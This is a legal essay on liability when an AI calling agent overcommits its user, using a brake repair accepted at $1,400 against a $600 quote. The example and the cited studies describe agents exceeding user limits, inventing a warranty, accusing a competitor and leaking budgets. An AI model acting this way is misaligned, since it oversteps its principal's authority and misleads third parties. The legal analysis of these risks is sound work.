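In English law, section 20 of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882 covers someone who signs a blank paper so that another person can turn it into a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money. The other person must fill it in strictly as authorised. If they write in too large a sum, they can't enforce the bill against the signer. But if someone else then buys the completed bill in good faith, without knowing of the problem, the signer has to pay it.

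English courts are also strict about ordinary contracts. In *United Dominions Trust v Western* (1976), the Court of Appeal held a car buyer to a loan agreement he had signed in blank, even though the dealer had entered figures the buyer hadn't agreed to. He could have escaped the agreement only by showing he had taken proper care, and signing a blank form made that very difficult.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar result in 1963. Someone who hands over a signed blank document must accept the completed text as their own declaration if a third party relies on it in good faith, even if the person who filled it in ignored the signer's wishes. The court reasoned by analogy with section 172 of the German Civil Code, which protects people who rely on a written power of attorney.

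If saying "yes" to an AI agent is like signing a blank form, this view is right about the user and the provider but mostly wrong about the garage. The $600 would matter in a dispute over whether the agent followed its instructions, but the garage could still claim $1,400.

The comparison isn't exact. The loan company received a document that the buyer had signed and let out of his hands. The garage never saw or heard the user's "yes", only a voice claiming to speak for a customer, and anyone could make such a call. The buyer could also have protected himself completely by waiting until the dealer had written in the figures, whereas the user could have set a price limit but couldn't read the agent's replies in advance. A court might therefore be more lenient towards the user than towards the buyer, especially if the prompt never invited the user to set a limit.

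### Terms that nobody reads

Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, considered a related problem in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). People sign printed forms without reading them, and courts had treated the signature as agreement to every clause. Llewellyn thought this was a fiction. He argued that people specifically agree to the type of transaction and to the few terms they bargained over. They also give what he called a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, provided its terms are not unreasonable or indecent and do not undermine the reasonable meaning of the bargained terms.

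Llewellyn's distinction between specific assent and general assent to the small print fits a one-word approval quite well. The user specifically agreed to a brake repair at this garage. Their "yes" also covers the routine matters that come with a booking, such as the time of the appointment, the garage's usual conditions and perhaps a modest deposit. The price is much harder to include. It is usually the first thing people bargain over, so general assent to the small print can't cover it. The false statement about the warranty and the accusation against the previous garage are not the sort of thing that comes with booking a repair.

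Llewellyn's approach and section 2.02 lead to much the same result here but protect people against different parties. Llewellyn wanted to protect customers from the business that wrote the form. The garage didn't write the agent's words and had no more control over them than the user did. His account therefore explains what the user agreed to better than it explains why the garage should bear the loss.

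His blanket assent also depends on there being a form to read. A court can decide whether a clause is unreasonable, and its decision helps everyone who signed the same form. Consumer groups and regulators can examine the form too. An AI agent may say something different on every call, so a user who gives blanket assent to its words can't rely on anyone else having checked them.

### Software is not a legal agent

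The main objection to the second view is that the law of agency does not apply to software, because software is not a legal agent, as a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement confirms. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott compares a computer program to a typewriter or a fax machine. If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for the user are the same as with any other instrument. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee who goes off on a "frolic" of their own.

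This is a serious problem for the user in the garage example. If the AI agent is like a fax machine, it makes no sense to ask whether it had authority to agree to $1,400. Someone whose fax machine garbles an order can't say that the machine exceeded its instructions, although they may be able to rely on the law of mistake.

The comparison with a fax machine is less convincing now than when DeMott wrote that essay, around the time the Restatement appeared. She was discussing programs that make transactions within programmed constraints. Unlike a fax machine, a calling agent has to work out what "arrange the brake repair" means. But this doesn't make it a legal agent. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes an apparent consensus on that point and uses agency law only as an "analytic lens". Kolt also quotes scholars who doubt that agency law is useful even for that, including Simon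 Chesterman, who argues that it stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble.

Desai and Riedl share the consensus, partly because software cannot consent to act for anyone. They instead use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, including agents exceeding their authority, agents serving someone else's interests, and third parties not knowing whom an agent is acting for.

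Some of their remedies are technical. An online shop's software accepts orders only in a fixed form, through an API, so an AI agent can't buy anything there without the shop's cooperation. Desai and Riedl think this, together with the safeguards that credit card companies and online marketplaces already provide, deals with many fears about rogue agents. They also want developers to train agents to be loyal to their users, and to have agents explain their actions so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

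A phone call lacks much of the protection that APIs offer. The receptionist can accept any price and any statement, and nothing checks them against a fixed list. A provider could give the agent a hard spending limit, or have it tell the garage that any price above $600 needs the customer's approval. The second measure would also protect the garage, but the garage would learn how much the customer was prepared to pay, which would weaken the customer's position in the negotiation.

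Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, are more sceptical of the comparison. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product and the user, so its loyalty is divided from the start. In a study they cite, most of the 23 language models tested recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Liability can't correct this directly, because an AI agent has no money or reputation to lose.

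Language models often miss constraints that users have set, particularly in long conversations or when there are several constraints at once. In one study, negotiating agents routinely departed from their users' limits. If these findings hold, AI agents regularly overreach. This helps the user argue that the agent went beyond its instructions, but makes it harder for the user to claim that the result was a surprise.

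An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, warns that consumers who think of the software as their agent in the legal sense may wrongly assume that it owes them loyalty and that they'll have a remedy if it fails. They may then say "yes" more readily than they should.

### Borrowing the test of scope

Supporters of the second view can reply that they need only the test in section 2.02, not the whole of agency law. That test is what a reasonable person would have understood the user to want. A court can apply it to the prompt, the "yes" and the earlier conversation without deciding whether software can consent, owe duties or pay damages. English law has done something similar since 1882, when Parliament limited what people could write on a signed blank to the authority they had received. UETA also leaves room for this approach, because it keeps existing law on attribution.

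The test would need some adjustment. Section 2.01 depends partly on what the agent actually believed, and a court has no good way to find that out about a language model. Cheong and colleagues point out that even the reasoning a model writes out is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer. Courts would therefore have to rely on the objective part of the test alone. Under section 2.02, a reasonable agent also interprets instructions in light of a duty of loyalty to the principal. Software owes no such duty, but a court could still ask whether a loyal person with the same information would have agreed to $1,400 without checking.

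A more difficult problem is that agency law also protects the other party. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that it lets people act through others while making sure they don't escape the consequences of that choice. If courts borrowed only the part that limits the user's responsibility, the garage would be worse off than if it had dealt with a person. It can usually sue a friend who agrees to a price without authority, but when an AI agent does so, there is nobody in that position to sue.

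A viewpoint in Communications of the ACM proposed giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, partly to protect the people who deal with them. That would do little to fill this gap, because the garage would gain little from suing a program that owns nothing. If the user is not responsible for the $1,400 and the garage shouldn't have to bear the loss either, the only party left is the provider.

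## The view that the company behind the agent should answer

If the agent had no authority to accept $1,400, the garage has lost a day's work and can't recover the loss from the agent, which owns nothing. On the third view, the provider should pay for that loss, and should also compensate the user if the law holds them to a price they never wanted. Supporters needn't show that the provider acted badly, because their main argument is that the provider can prevent such calls more cheaply than anyone else.

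### What the provider controls

The user in the garage example mentioned a quote and said "yes". The provider chose the language model, wrote the standing instructions that make the agent patient or pushy, and let the agent accept a price without checking. It also designed the prompt that the user answered, which could have read "Shall I arrange the brake repair for up to $600?" because the figure was already in the conversation.

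The provider is also better placed to learn from mistakes. A user whose agent overpays sees one bad call and can't tell whether it was a fluke, while the provider may have records of the same mistake in thousands of calls. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt notes that developers can have agents log their activities automatically. They can also read the reasoning a model writes out, though it is unreliable. People outside the leading companies know little about how the agents work or how they performed in safety tests.

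Having users follow every call themselves would defeat the purpose of an agent. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of relying on people to monitor systems designed to improve on human performance. With phone calls, the problem is mostly time, since a user who follows all 25 minutes of a call to Comcast saves little time by having an agent make it.

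### What a price check would save

Lawyers and economists call the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", an idea that owes much to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. If the law makes this party pay for the loss, that party will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Havu, a legal scholar at the University of Helsinki, applies similar reasoning to AI. Havu argues that, because AI systems don't yet operate fully autonomously, liability rules should give the people involved an incentive to reduce the social cost of harm efficiently.

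In this invented example, a provider's agents make a million calls a year. In one call in 200, the agent agrees to a price far above what the user expected. Each of these 5,000 calls costs the user and the business a combined $300 in cancelled work, unwanted repairs and time spent arguing. The total loss is $1.5 million a year, or $1.50 a call averaged over all calls.

Suppose users follow the live transcript of every call and catch 80% of the bad deals. If this takes ten minutes a call and their time is worth $15 an hour, it costs $2.50 a call.

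Alternatively, the provider could build a price check. Before the agent accepts a price, the software compares it with any figure the user has mentioned and asks the user about any large difference. The check costs $200,000 a year to run. It also interrupts one call in 20 for a minute, and the users' lost time adds $12,500 in total. Suppose it catches 90% of the bad deals.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
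|---|---|---|---|
| Users follow every call | $2,500,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,300,000 worse off |
| Provider builds a price check | $212,500 | $1,350,000 | $1,137,500 better off |

If users bear the losses, they have no financial reason to monitor their calls, because attention worth $2.50 saves only $1.20. They can't build the price check themselves. They could in theory pay the provider to add one, but they have little reason to pay extra when they can't easily tell an agent that overpays in one call in 200 from one that overpays in one call in 2,000. If the provider bears the losses, it can spend $200,000 to avoid $1.35 million in claims.

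The conclusion depends on the assumptions. Below about 150,000 calls a year, the check would cost more than it saved, so a small start-up might have no good reason to build it. The user also has a cheaper precaution than following the call. Typing "no more than $600" takes perhaps ten seconds, worth about four cents, and would prevent many of the same losses if the agent obeyed. But Cheong and colleagues point out that agents often don't. It would probably be best for the provider to ask for a maximum price in the prompt and enforce it with conventional software rather than the language model. Only the provider could build this, though the user would supply the number.

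Prices are also easier to check than most of what an agent says. To stop the agent from inventing a warranty, the provider would need to check the agent's factual statements against what the user had told it, without holding up the conversation. The argument for making the provider pay is therefore stronger for the $1,400 than for some of the agent's other statements.

### Kolt's three questions

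Kolt asks who should be liable for harm that AI agents cause, in what circumstances, and under what standard of care. Kolt uses agency law as a guide to these questions, but does not claim that it applies directly to AI agents.

Deciding who should be liable is difficult because several companies may have contributed to one call. One may have trained the model, another built the calling product, and a third adapted it for a particular trade. If liability depended on blame, each could say that the agent acted autonomously, though AB 316 has now removed that excuse in California. Copying agency law too closely could make matters worse, because a principal's liability for harm often depends on how much control they have over the agent. A company could then reduce its liability by controlling its software less.

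Kolt suggests looking instead at each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Relevant evidence would include whether a party could see safety test results and change how the agent works. In the garage example, the provider should pay by both criteria. The result could be different for a large company that builds its own calling agent on a start-up's software and instructs it to bargain aggressively. The resources criterion is harder to defend than the prevention one. A party's ability to afford a loss helps ensure that the victim gets paid, but it doesn't explain why that party owes the money.

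Kolt draws on two rules in the Restatement to address when liability should arise. A principal is liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if the principal authorised or ratified it, and this rule could serve as a model for users' liability. A principal is also liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling the agent. Kolt proposes a comparable rule for the companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under that rule, the garage could argue that the provider was careless to release a negotiating agent that ignored a quote in its own conversation, and it wouldn't matter that nobody at the provider knew about this call.

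The Restatement limits liability for negligence to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable, but doesn't propose a replacement.

The standard of care in agency law rises with an agent's special skills. By analogy, an AI agent built to negotiate repair bills should meet a higher standard than a general assistant that occasionally makes calls. Kolt warns that large companies might avoid the higher standard by leaving specialised agents to smaller companies with less money to spend on safety.

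*Governing AI Agents* supports the third view only in part. Kolt concludes that developers, deployers and users should all be accountable, and cites work by the legal scholar Miriam Buiten arguing that developers and users should share liability because neither fully controls the system.

### The European Law Institute's proposals

The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit that drafts proposals for European law, has set out suppliers' duties in more detail. In April 2025, its fellows adopted 25 model rules on AI-driven "digital assistants" for consumers (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The rules are not law, but Christian Twigg-Flesner, who led the drafting with three colleagues, hopes legislators will draw on them.

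The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises a launch event in June at which Marie Jull Sørensen, another of the drafters, explained the main duties. Article 6 requires suppliers either to build in a step at which the consumer must confirm or can object, or to let the consumer opt out entirely. An agent with a confirmation step waits for the user to agree, while one with an objection step goes ahead unless the user stops it.

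The garage's customer said "yes" before there was a price. If that were enough, article 6 would give users little protection on phone calls. It would protect them much more if they had to confirm the deal itself. The agent would then tell the user that the garage wanted $1,400, including a $200 deposit that the user would lose by cancelling. Grok Bot did something similar when it asked Peter Yang to approve Comcast's final terms. For an objection step, the agent could tell the garage that the booking would become firm at six o'clock unless the customer cancelled. Neither step would undo the remarks about the warranty and the previous garage.

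The model rules also address suppliers' conflicts of interest. A supplier might earn a commission from garages on every booking, and so gain from an agent that agrees to high prices. Kolt raises a related case in which one company's agents represent both the buyer and the seller. Suppliers would also have to warn users about trading partners they know to be problematic, using what they learn from other users' calls. If fifty customers had complained that a garage inflated its bills, the supplier would have to tell the next customer before the agent booked anything.

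A separate part of the model rules covers suppliers' liability to third parties. This matters to the garage because article 22 limits when a consumer is responsible for an assistant's unexpected behaviour. If the garage can't hold the user to the $1,400 and has no contract with the provider, a direct claim against the provider may be its only way to recover anything.

Some binding European rules may come from the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, includes AI agents acting on people's behalf among the subjects the proposal tackles, but argues that it still leaves too much responsibility with users. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and the Commission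 could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some infringements. A provider might break such a ban if its prompt offered to "arrange" a repair and hid that the agent could commit the user to any price. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the proposal.

### What providers' terms say now

Providers' terms usually put the responsibility on the customer. Cursor's terms describe Grok Bot's approval controls as "aids only", so the company designs the prompt that reassures the user but promises nothing about how well it works.

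Cursor's exception for its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct would rarely help a user, because leaving out a price check would probably count as ordinary carelessness at most. A user would have a better case if the company's records showed thousands of similar complaints that it had done nothing about, but the user would have to get those records from the company.

Even if a court accepted the third view, the user could still bear the loss under a clause requiring them to indemnify the provider. If the previous garage sued the provider over the remark about faked inspection reports and won $5,000, the provider could demand that sum from the user. A legislature that wanted providers to bear such losses would have to restrict these clauses as well as create a right to sue.

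The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms already gives consumers some protection. A standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. A clause that makes the consumer pay for the provider's design mistakes seems open to challenge under this rule, although a court would have to consider it in the context of the whole contract.

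In the United States, the provider's terms have more influence. Fortnow and Kim explain that the licence agreement governs an AI product that a company licenses, while the default rules of commercial law govern one that it sells. If the AI is a service, the provider's terms of service would probably apply. A calling agent that runs on the provider's computers looks more like a service than a product the user has bought, so a user who wants to recover money will usually have to start with those terms.

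### Product liability and purely financial loss

Product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that the manufacturer was careless. It would be an obvious basis for holding the company behind an agent responsible, but it mostly doesn't cover someone who lost only money because of what the agent said.

According to Berbari and Laws, American courts have historically treated software as a service or as information rather than a product, because it is intangible. This may be changing. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. A missing price check seems like a defect, while an invented warranty is closer to an expression.

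Even if a court treats the agent as a product, American law generally doesn't allow product liability claims for financial loss alone. The claimant needs a physical injury or damage to property other than the product. The user's $200 and the garage's empty day are only financial losses. It would be different if the agent wrongly told the garage that the brakes needed no inspection and they failed on the way home.

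The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. It compensates only individuals, so a garage that trades as a company couldn't claim under it. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to claim for harm caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

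### The danger of deterring useful products

Two speakers at the institute's launch event in 2025 thought that the model rules might be too demanding for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, welcomed their contribution to legal certainty but warned that some of them could undermine innovation by imposing rigid obligations. The European Law Institute reported that Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, suggested that some liability provisions might be too burdensome. Tang also worried about fairness to traders when digital assistants behave unpredictably. Satisfying both of her concerns would be hard, because the consumer has to bear any loss that neither the supplier nor the trader bears.

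In the invented example, the provider's burden is small. The price check costs 20 cents a call, and the bad deals it misses cost another 15 cents. If the provider had to pay for both, it could add 35 cents to the price of each call, and users would still be better off than if they bore the original $1.50 themselves.

Other losses are much harder to price. One false accusation against a business could cost more than hundreds of overpriced repairs, and a new company has little experience to help it estimate how often this will happen. Insurance could help, but an insurer has to make the same estimate. The model rules partly address this objection by adjusting the obligations to the size of the business. That helps small companies, but it may leave their users and the people their agents call with less protection.

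A provider might also respond to liability by making its agent too cautious. The agent could ask the user to approve every price, date and condition. This would create a detailed record of consent, but users would tire of the requests and review them less carefully.

### Careless users

Users may also take less care if somebody else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. A user who knows that the provider will refund any overpayment has less reason to mention the $600 quote or to look at the transcript.

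Suppose full compensation leads users in the invented example to stop mentioning prices. Bad deals double to one call in 100, which would raise the loss to $3 million without the price check. The check now has fewer figures to compare, so it catches only half of the bad deals. The remaining loss is $1.5 million, the same as before the provider built the check.

This result depends on the numbers chosen, and users would still have reasons to be careful, since cancelling a repair can take an afternoon even if they get their money back. But the example shows why the provider shouldn't pay for everything. A law could reduce the user's compensation if they refused to set a limit when the prompt asked for one, or if they watched the agent exceed it and did nothing. It could also make the user bear the first $50 of any loss. These rules would encourage users to take the four-cent precaution of typing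 a limit without requiring them to supervise their calls.

The provider also has less control over an agent that the user has customised. A provider could have stopped the Business Insider journalist's agent from inventing competitors' prices, but the journalist had asked the agent to be impatient and so was partly responsible for its manner.

### Bound to the garage, compensated by the provider

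The law can hold the user to the garage's price and still make the assistant's provider pay in the end, because the user has a separate relationship with each. The European Law Institute distinguishes the consumer's contract with the supplier of the assistant from the consumer's contract with the business. The garage relied on the second contract and doesn't need to know anything about the first.

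Suppose a court holds the user to the $1,400 booking. If the user cancels and the garage claims nothing further, they lose the $200 deposit and can try to recover it from the provider. If they go ahead with the repair, they lose $800 if another garage would have done the same work for $600. If the $1,400 also paid for new brake discs worth $500 to the user, the loss is only $300.

The user then needs a legal reason for the provider to pay. They could argue that the provider broke its contract by supplying an agent that didn't work as promised. Stern and Greenwood also think the company operating the software could be the user's legal agent. If it is, it may also have to cover the overspending, as in Riedl and Desai's example of the $100 limit. The user's difficulty is again that $600 was only a quote.

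Consumers in the EU could rely on the 2019 directive on digital content and digital services. It requires a digital service to perform as a consumer can reasonably expect, and a provider generally can't exclude this duty in its terms. The directive might let the user end a subscription or pay less for it. But it has no special rules for AI and leaves compensation to national law, so a claim for the $200 would depend on the country.

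Few people will sue over $200, especially if they need the provider's records to prove what went wrong. This weakens the least-cost-avoider argument in practice. If only one user in ten makes a claim, building the price check in the invented example saves the provider $135,000 but costs $200,000. Liability would then give the provider no financial reason to build the check unless claims became easier to bring, for example through automatic refunds or a single case on behalf of many users, or a regulator fined the provider for leaving it out.

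## When the other side may hold the user to a promise

To enforce the $1,400 booking, the garage may have to prove only that it reasonably believed the user wanted it. People disagree about how far this protection should go, especially about whether the other side's reliance on an agent's promise is enough to bind a user who couldn't have expected that promise.

The legal rules differ mainly on whether a surprised user can escape the promise even if the garage had no reason to suspect that something was wrong.

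### What the garage could see

Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority, unlike actual authority, depends on what the other party reasonably believes. Section 2.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement also requires that belief to be "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning something the principal said or did.

An agent therefore can't give itself authority by claiming to have it. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model jury instruction, states that apparent agency can "never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Under this instruction, the garage would have to prove that the user's words or actions, intentionally or not, led it to believe that the caller was the user's agent. It would also have to prove that it reasonably relied on this belief, to its detriment. The Restatement's definition doesn't mention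 detriment. This difference could matter if the user cancels ten minutes after the call, before the garage has turned anyone away.

Nothing in the original example meets this test. The user said "yes" in a conversation the garage never saw, and everything the garage heard came from the agent. The garage would have a much better case if the user had told it that an assistant would ring to settle the price. Its case would also be better if the user had paid for earlier repairs the same agent booked, although three tyre changes at $90 each wouldn't make it reasonable to believe that the agent could agree to $1,400.

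The $200 deposit is harder to classify. If the agent paid it with a card the user had stored with the provider, the garage saw a payment in the customer's name, and the user had made that payment possible. But the agent, not the user, used the card, and someone with a stolen card could have done the same.

A related doctrine, estoppel, may help the garage more. According to Open Casebook, section 2.05 of the Restatement covers a principal who carelessly led someone to believe that an agent had authority, or who knew of the mistaken belief and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. That would probably include a user who watched the agent accept $1,400 in the live transcript and said nothing for two days. The garage could also argue that letting software make calls without a price limit is careless, but a court might hesitate to blame a user for saying "yes" to a prompt that never mentioned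 a price.

A business is more likely than a car owner to have given the other side a reason to rely on its agent. A dealer that puts a chatbot on its website invites customers to deal with the chatbot. But a customer must also reasonably believe that the dealer authorised what the chatbot agreed to. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an American who persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car. No customer could seriously believe that the dealer had authorised that price.

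### A tool's words or an agent's words

The rule that an agent can't vouch for its own authority helps the user only if a court treats the software like an agent. If the software is only a tool, like DeMott's fax machine, the garage doesn't need to show apparent authority. The garage would therefore want the court to treat the software as a tool, while the user would want the court to treat it as something more like an assistant with limited permission.

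Gilbert + Tobin point out that two companies have argued, unsuccessfully and for opposite reasons, that software was more than a tool. Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for its chatbot, while the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine wanted a trading program's knowledge to count against the company that used it.

The legal scholar Oliver, whom the firm quotes, argues that courts needn't work out what an AI program believed, because anyone who sets one up to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms it offers. This argument fits the dealer's chatbot better than the garage's call, because a receptionist who thinks the caller is human doesn't know that anyone set up a program and so can't infer an offer from it. Lauren Scholz argues that vague instructions to an algorithm don't show enough intention to support a promise. On that view, "arrange the brake repair" might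 not bind the user to any price.

*Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Bayern's objection that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected actions by algorithms. It suggests, as a compromise, that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as AI agents become more autonomous. That would help users whose agents negotiate freely more than users whose software follows a fixed script.

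In European law, the orthodox view is that an AI agent binds its user only if it acts under an authority enforceable against third parties, according to Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*. An online contract also requires information beforehand, a chance to review and correct the order, and confirmation.

### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law applies once a court has attributed the agent's action to the user. The garage can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the garage knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Both conditions are necessary, so if the garage had no reason to suspect that the user didn't expect the action, it can still rely on it.

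A court would consider what the user could reasonably have expected when the agent acted, so this particular user's surprise alone isn't enough. It would look at the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract, trade customs and perhaps any information the user had about the system. According to a view stated during the drafting, an action is unexpected if the party, knowing about it from the start, would have refused the contract or accepted only on fundamentally different terms.

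A user who had been quoted $600 would probably have refused to pay $1,400. But brake repairs sometimes cost that much, and the garage didn't know about the quote, so it could still rely on the booking. If the price were $14,000, which is more than many used cars are worth, the garage should have realised that the user couldn't have expected it, and article 8 would release the user.

The answer at $1,400 changes if the $600 quote came from the same garage. The garage would then know what the customer expected, and would have reason to doubt a caller who accepted more than twice as much without asking why. The garage might also have learned the figure from the agent. In a study Gilbert + Tobin cite, AI agents shopping for phones routinely disclosed their users' private budget limits despite instructions not to. If the agent had told the garage "my customer was hoping for about $600", that would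 have weakened the user's bargaining position, but it would also help the user argue that the garage should have doubted the agent's acceptance.

Article 8 can also remove only part of a contract. UNCITRAL's guide mentions a party denying that particular terms from an unexpected message are in the contract, so a user might keep the booking and dispute only the non-refundable deposit. But the article doesn't settle who has to prove what the garage should have known, and countries can adopt the Model Law without it. Participants in the drafting thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might interfere with national contract law. The parties can also agree on a different rule, which is realistic for two companies that trade every week but not for a car owner who rings a garage once.

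### The institute's rule for consumers

Article 22 of the European Law Institute's 2025 model rules would limit the attribution of an assistant's actions to a consumer if the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. The institute describes this as a safeguard against malfunction or overreach. Its summary includes no condition about the trader's knowledge, but the summary is brief, and the article itself may contain one.

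This makes no difference at $14,000, because the price is far beyond what the user could expect and the garage should have noticed that. But it could decide the $1,400 case. If only the consumer's reasonable expectations count, the user could get out of the booking by showing that a sensible assistant wouldn't more than double a known quote without asking, and the garage would lose the booking despite having done nothing wrong. If the garage's knowledge counts too, the result is much the same as under UNCITRAL's article 8.

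Sophia Tang's worry about fairness to traders makes more sense if the trader's knowledge doesn't count. If it did count, a garage that ignored an obvious error would have little to complain about. Tang also questioned whether the institute had really moved away from agency law by calling assistants "tools", since its rules have agent-like features. Article 22 seems to be one of these, because releasing the consumer from what the assistant said, without considering what the garage could have known, would be odd if the assistant were only a tool.

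Consumers still arguably deserve more protection than businesses. A garage can call the customer to confirm a large booking, and it can spread the cost of an occasional cancellation over many jobs. This argument is weaker for a mechanic who works alone, and weaker still when it is the consumer who relies on a business's agent. If a garage's AI receptionist offers a $300 brake repair by mistake, the customer may reasonably think it's a promotion.

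### Draft terms for businesses that deal regularly

Two companies can agree in advance on what happens when an agent does something surprising. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides clauses for this, to be used in a long-term contract or an online platform's rules. It is a working draft from May that the European Law Institute has not approved. It contains three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome" and four ways of dealing with one.

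Suppose a delivery firm has a contract with the garage under which AI agents may book repairs costing up to $5,000 a van. As the contract allows, the firm sets its own agent a limit of $600 for a brake repair. The agent ignores this limit.

| The outcome is unexpected if it... | At $1,400 | At $14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| falls outside the limits or purposes in the contract | No, it is below $5,000 | Yes |
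| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Probably not | Yes |
| departs from the limits or objectives the user set | Yes, it is above $600 | Yes |

The choice of definition therefore decides the $1,400 case. The third definition would release the firm because of a number the garage never saw. The first protects the garage better, but it depends on careful drafting. If the contract had no maximum price, the firm might be bound even by the $14,000 booking, because repairing brakes is one of the contract's purposes.

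None of the definitions requires the garage to have known the firm would be surprised. The draft is meant to let companies adopt the substance of UNCITRAL's Model Law by contract, but on this point it favors the agent's user more than article 8 does.

The four options for attribution all start from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of its own system's actions. They differ in what happens after an unexpected outcome:

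- Under option A, the firm isn't bound, and it doesn't have to notify the garage.
- Under option B, the firm can object promptly if it could not reasonably have expected the action, but both parties have to agree to release it.
- Under option C, the firm isn't bound but must promptly give notice, or it can give notice that it accepts the deal after all.
- Under option D, the firm isn't bound if it gives prompt notice, but it loses this protection if it stays silent or waits too long.

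At $14,000, the firm escapes under option A even if the garage has already ordered parts. Under option B it could remain bound if the garage refuses to release it. At $1,400, the firm can use options A, C and D only if the contract adopts the third definition, while an objection under option B would probably fail. Option C, like ratification, has the disadvantage that the firm can keep surprising bargains and reject surprising losses. Option D seems fairest to the garage, which can start work once the time for prompt notice has passed.

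A car owner is unlikely to have a contract like this with a garage. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner think some of the terms could eventually suit consumers, but only after they are changed to take account of the law on unfair terms.

### Errors by the user's own agent

In the United States, section 10 of UETA deals with errors in electronic transactions. Its most generous rule lets an individual undo an error, but only one the individual made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, so it doesn't cover errors made by a user's own agent. If the garage's owner meant to offer a repair for $400 but typed $40 in a message to the user's agent, the owner might be able to undo the error, provided the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The owner would also have to notify the user promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from the mistake.

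The rule doesn't help a user whose own agent made the error, because the drafters left such errors to the rest of section 10 or to the law of mistake. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* suggests that section 10 may be relevant to misread prompts and hallucinations, but only the parts less favorable to the user would apply.

One of them applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. The delivery firm and the garage might agree that any price above $1,000 needs a code from the firm's manager. If the firm followed the procedure but the garage didn't, the firm could avoid the booking, provided the garage would have found the error by following it. A consumer making a single call will rarely have agreed on such a procedure.

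Section 10 also concerns errors in transmission, and there was none here, since the agent accepted $1,400 and the garage heard $1,400. The user would therefore have to rely on the general law of mistake. In the United States, a party can sometimes undo a contract because of their own mistake if the other party had reason to know of it, but not if the mistaken party bore the risk. This rule could help the user if the agent had accepted $14,000, but at $1,400 the garage had no reason to know of a mistake. A court might also decide that someone who lets software negotiate without a limit has accepted the risk of overpaying.

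### If the garage knows that the caller is an AI agent

The garage might be less entitled to rely on an acceptance that it knows came from an AI agent. In the phone-shopping study that Gilbert + Tobin cite, agents paid substantially more than the user's budget about 10% of the time, and nearly 20% of the time when the budget was in the middle of the range.

The following numbers are invented, apart from the 10% error rate. AI agents call the garage for 1,000 customers, 300 of whom would willingly pay $1,400 for new brakes. The agents accept for all 300, and by mistake for 70 (10%) of the other 700, so about 19% of the acceptances are mistakes. If human assistants made the calls with a 1% error rate, about 2% of the acceptances would be mistakes.

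Suppose only one customer in 1,000 would willingly pay $14,000, and callers accept that absurd price by mistake just 1% of the time. There will still be about ten mistaken acceptances for every genuine one, whether the callers are people or software.

The garage therefore has some reason to check a $1,400 booking if it knows the caller is an AI agent, but about four in five acceptances at that price are still genuine. A very high price is a much stronger warning. A national chain that takes hundreds of calls from AI agents would also have more reason than a workshop with two mechanics to know how often the agents overspend.

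The same knowledge can count against the user, because if agents are known to overspend, the user could have expected it too. Gilbert + Tobin make a similar point about article 8, warning that reasonableness is an uncertain standard for a technology that people should expect to behave unexpectedly. A company that has tested its agent on thousands of calls would find it harder to claim surprise than a car owner using an agent for the first time.

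Asking the agent whether its customer has approved the price would be sensible, but it wouldn't create apparent authority, because the answer would again come only from the agent.

### When both sides use software

If the garage also uses an AI agent, nobody there hears the price during the call. A court then has to decide whose knowledge counts as the garage's.

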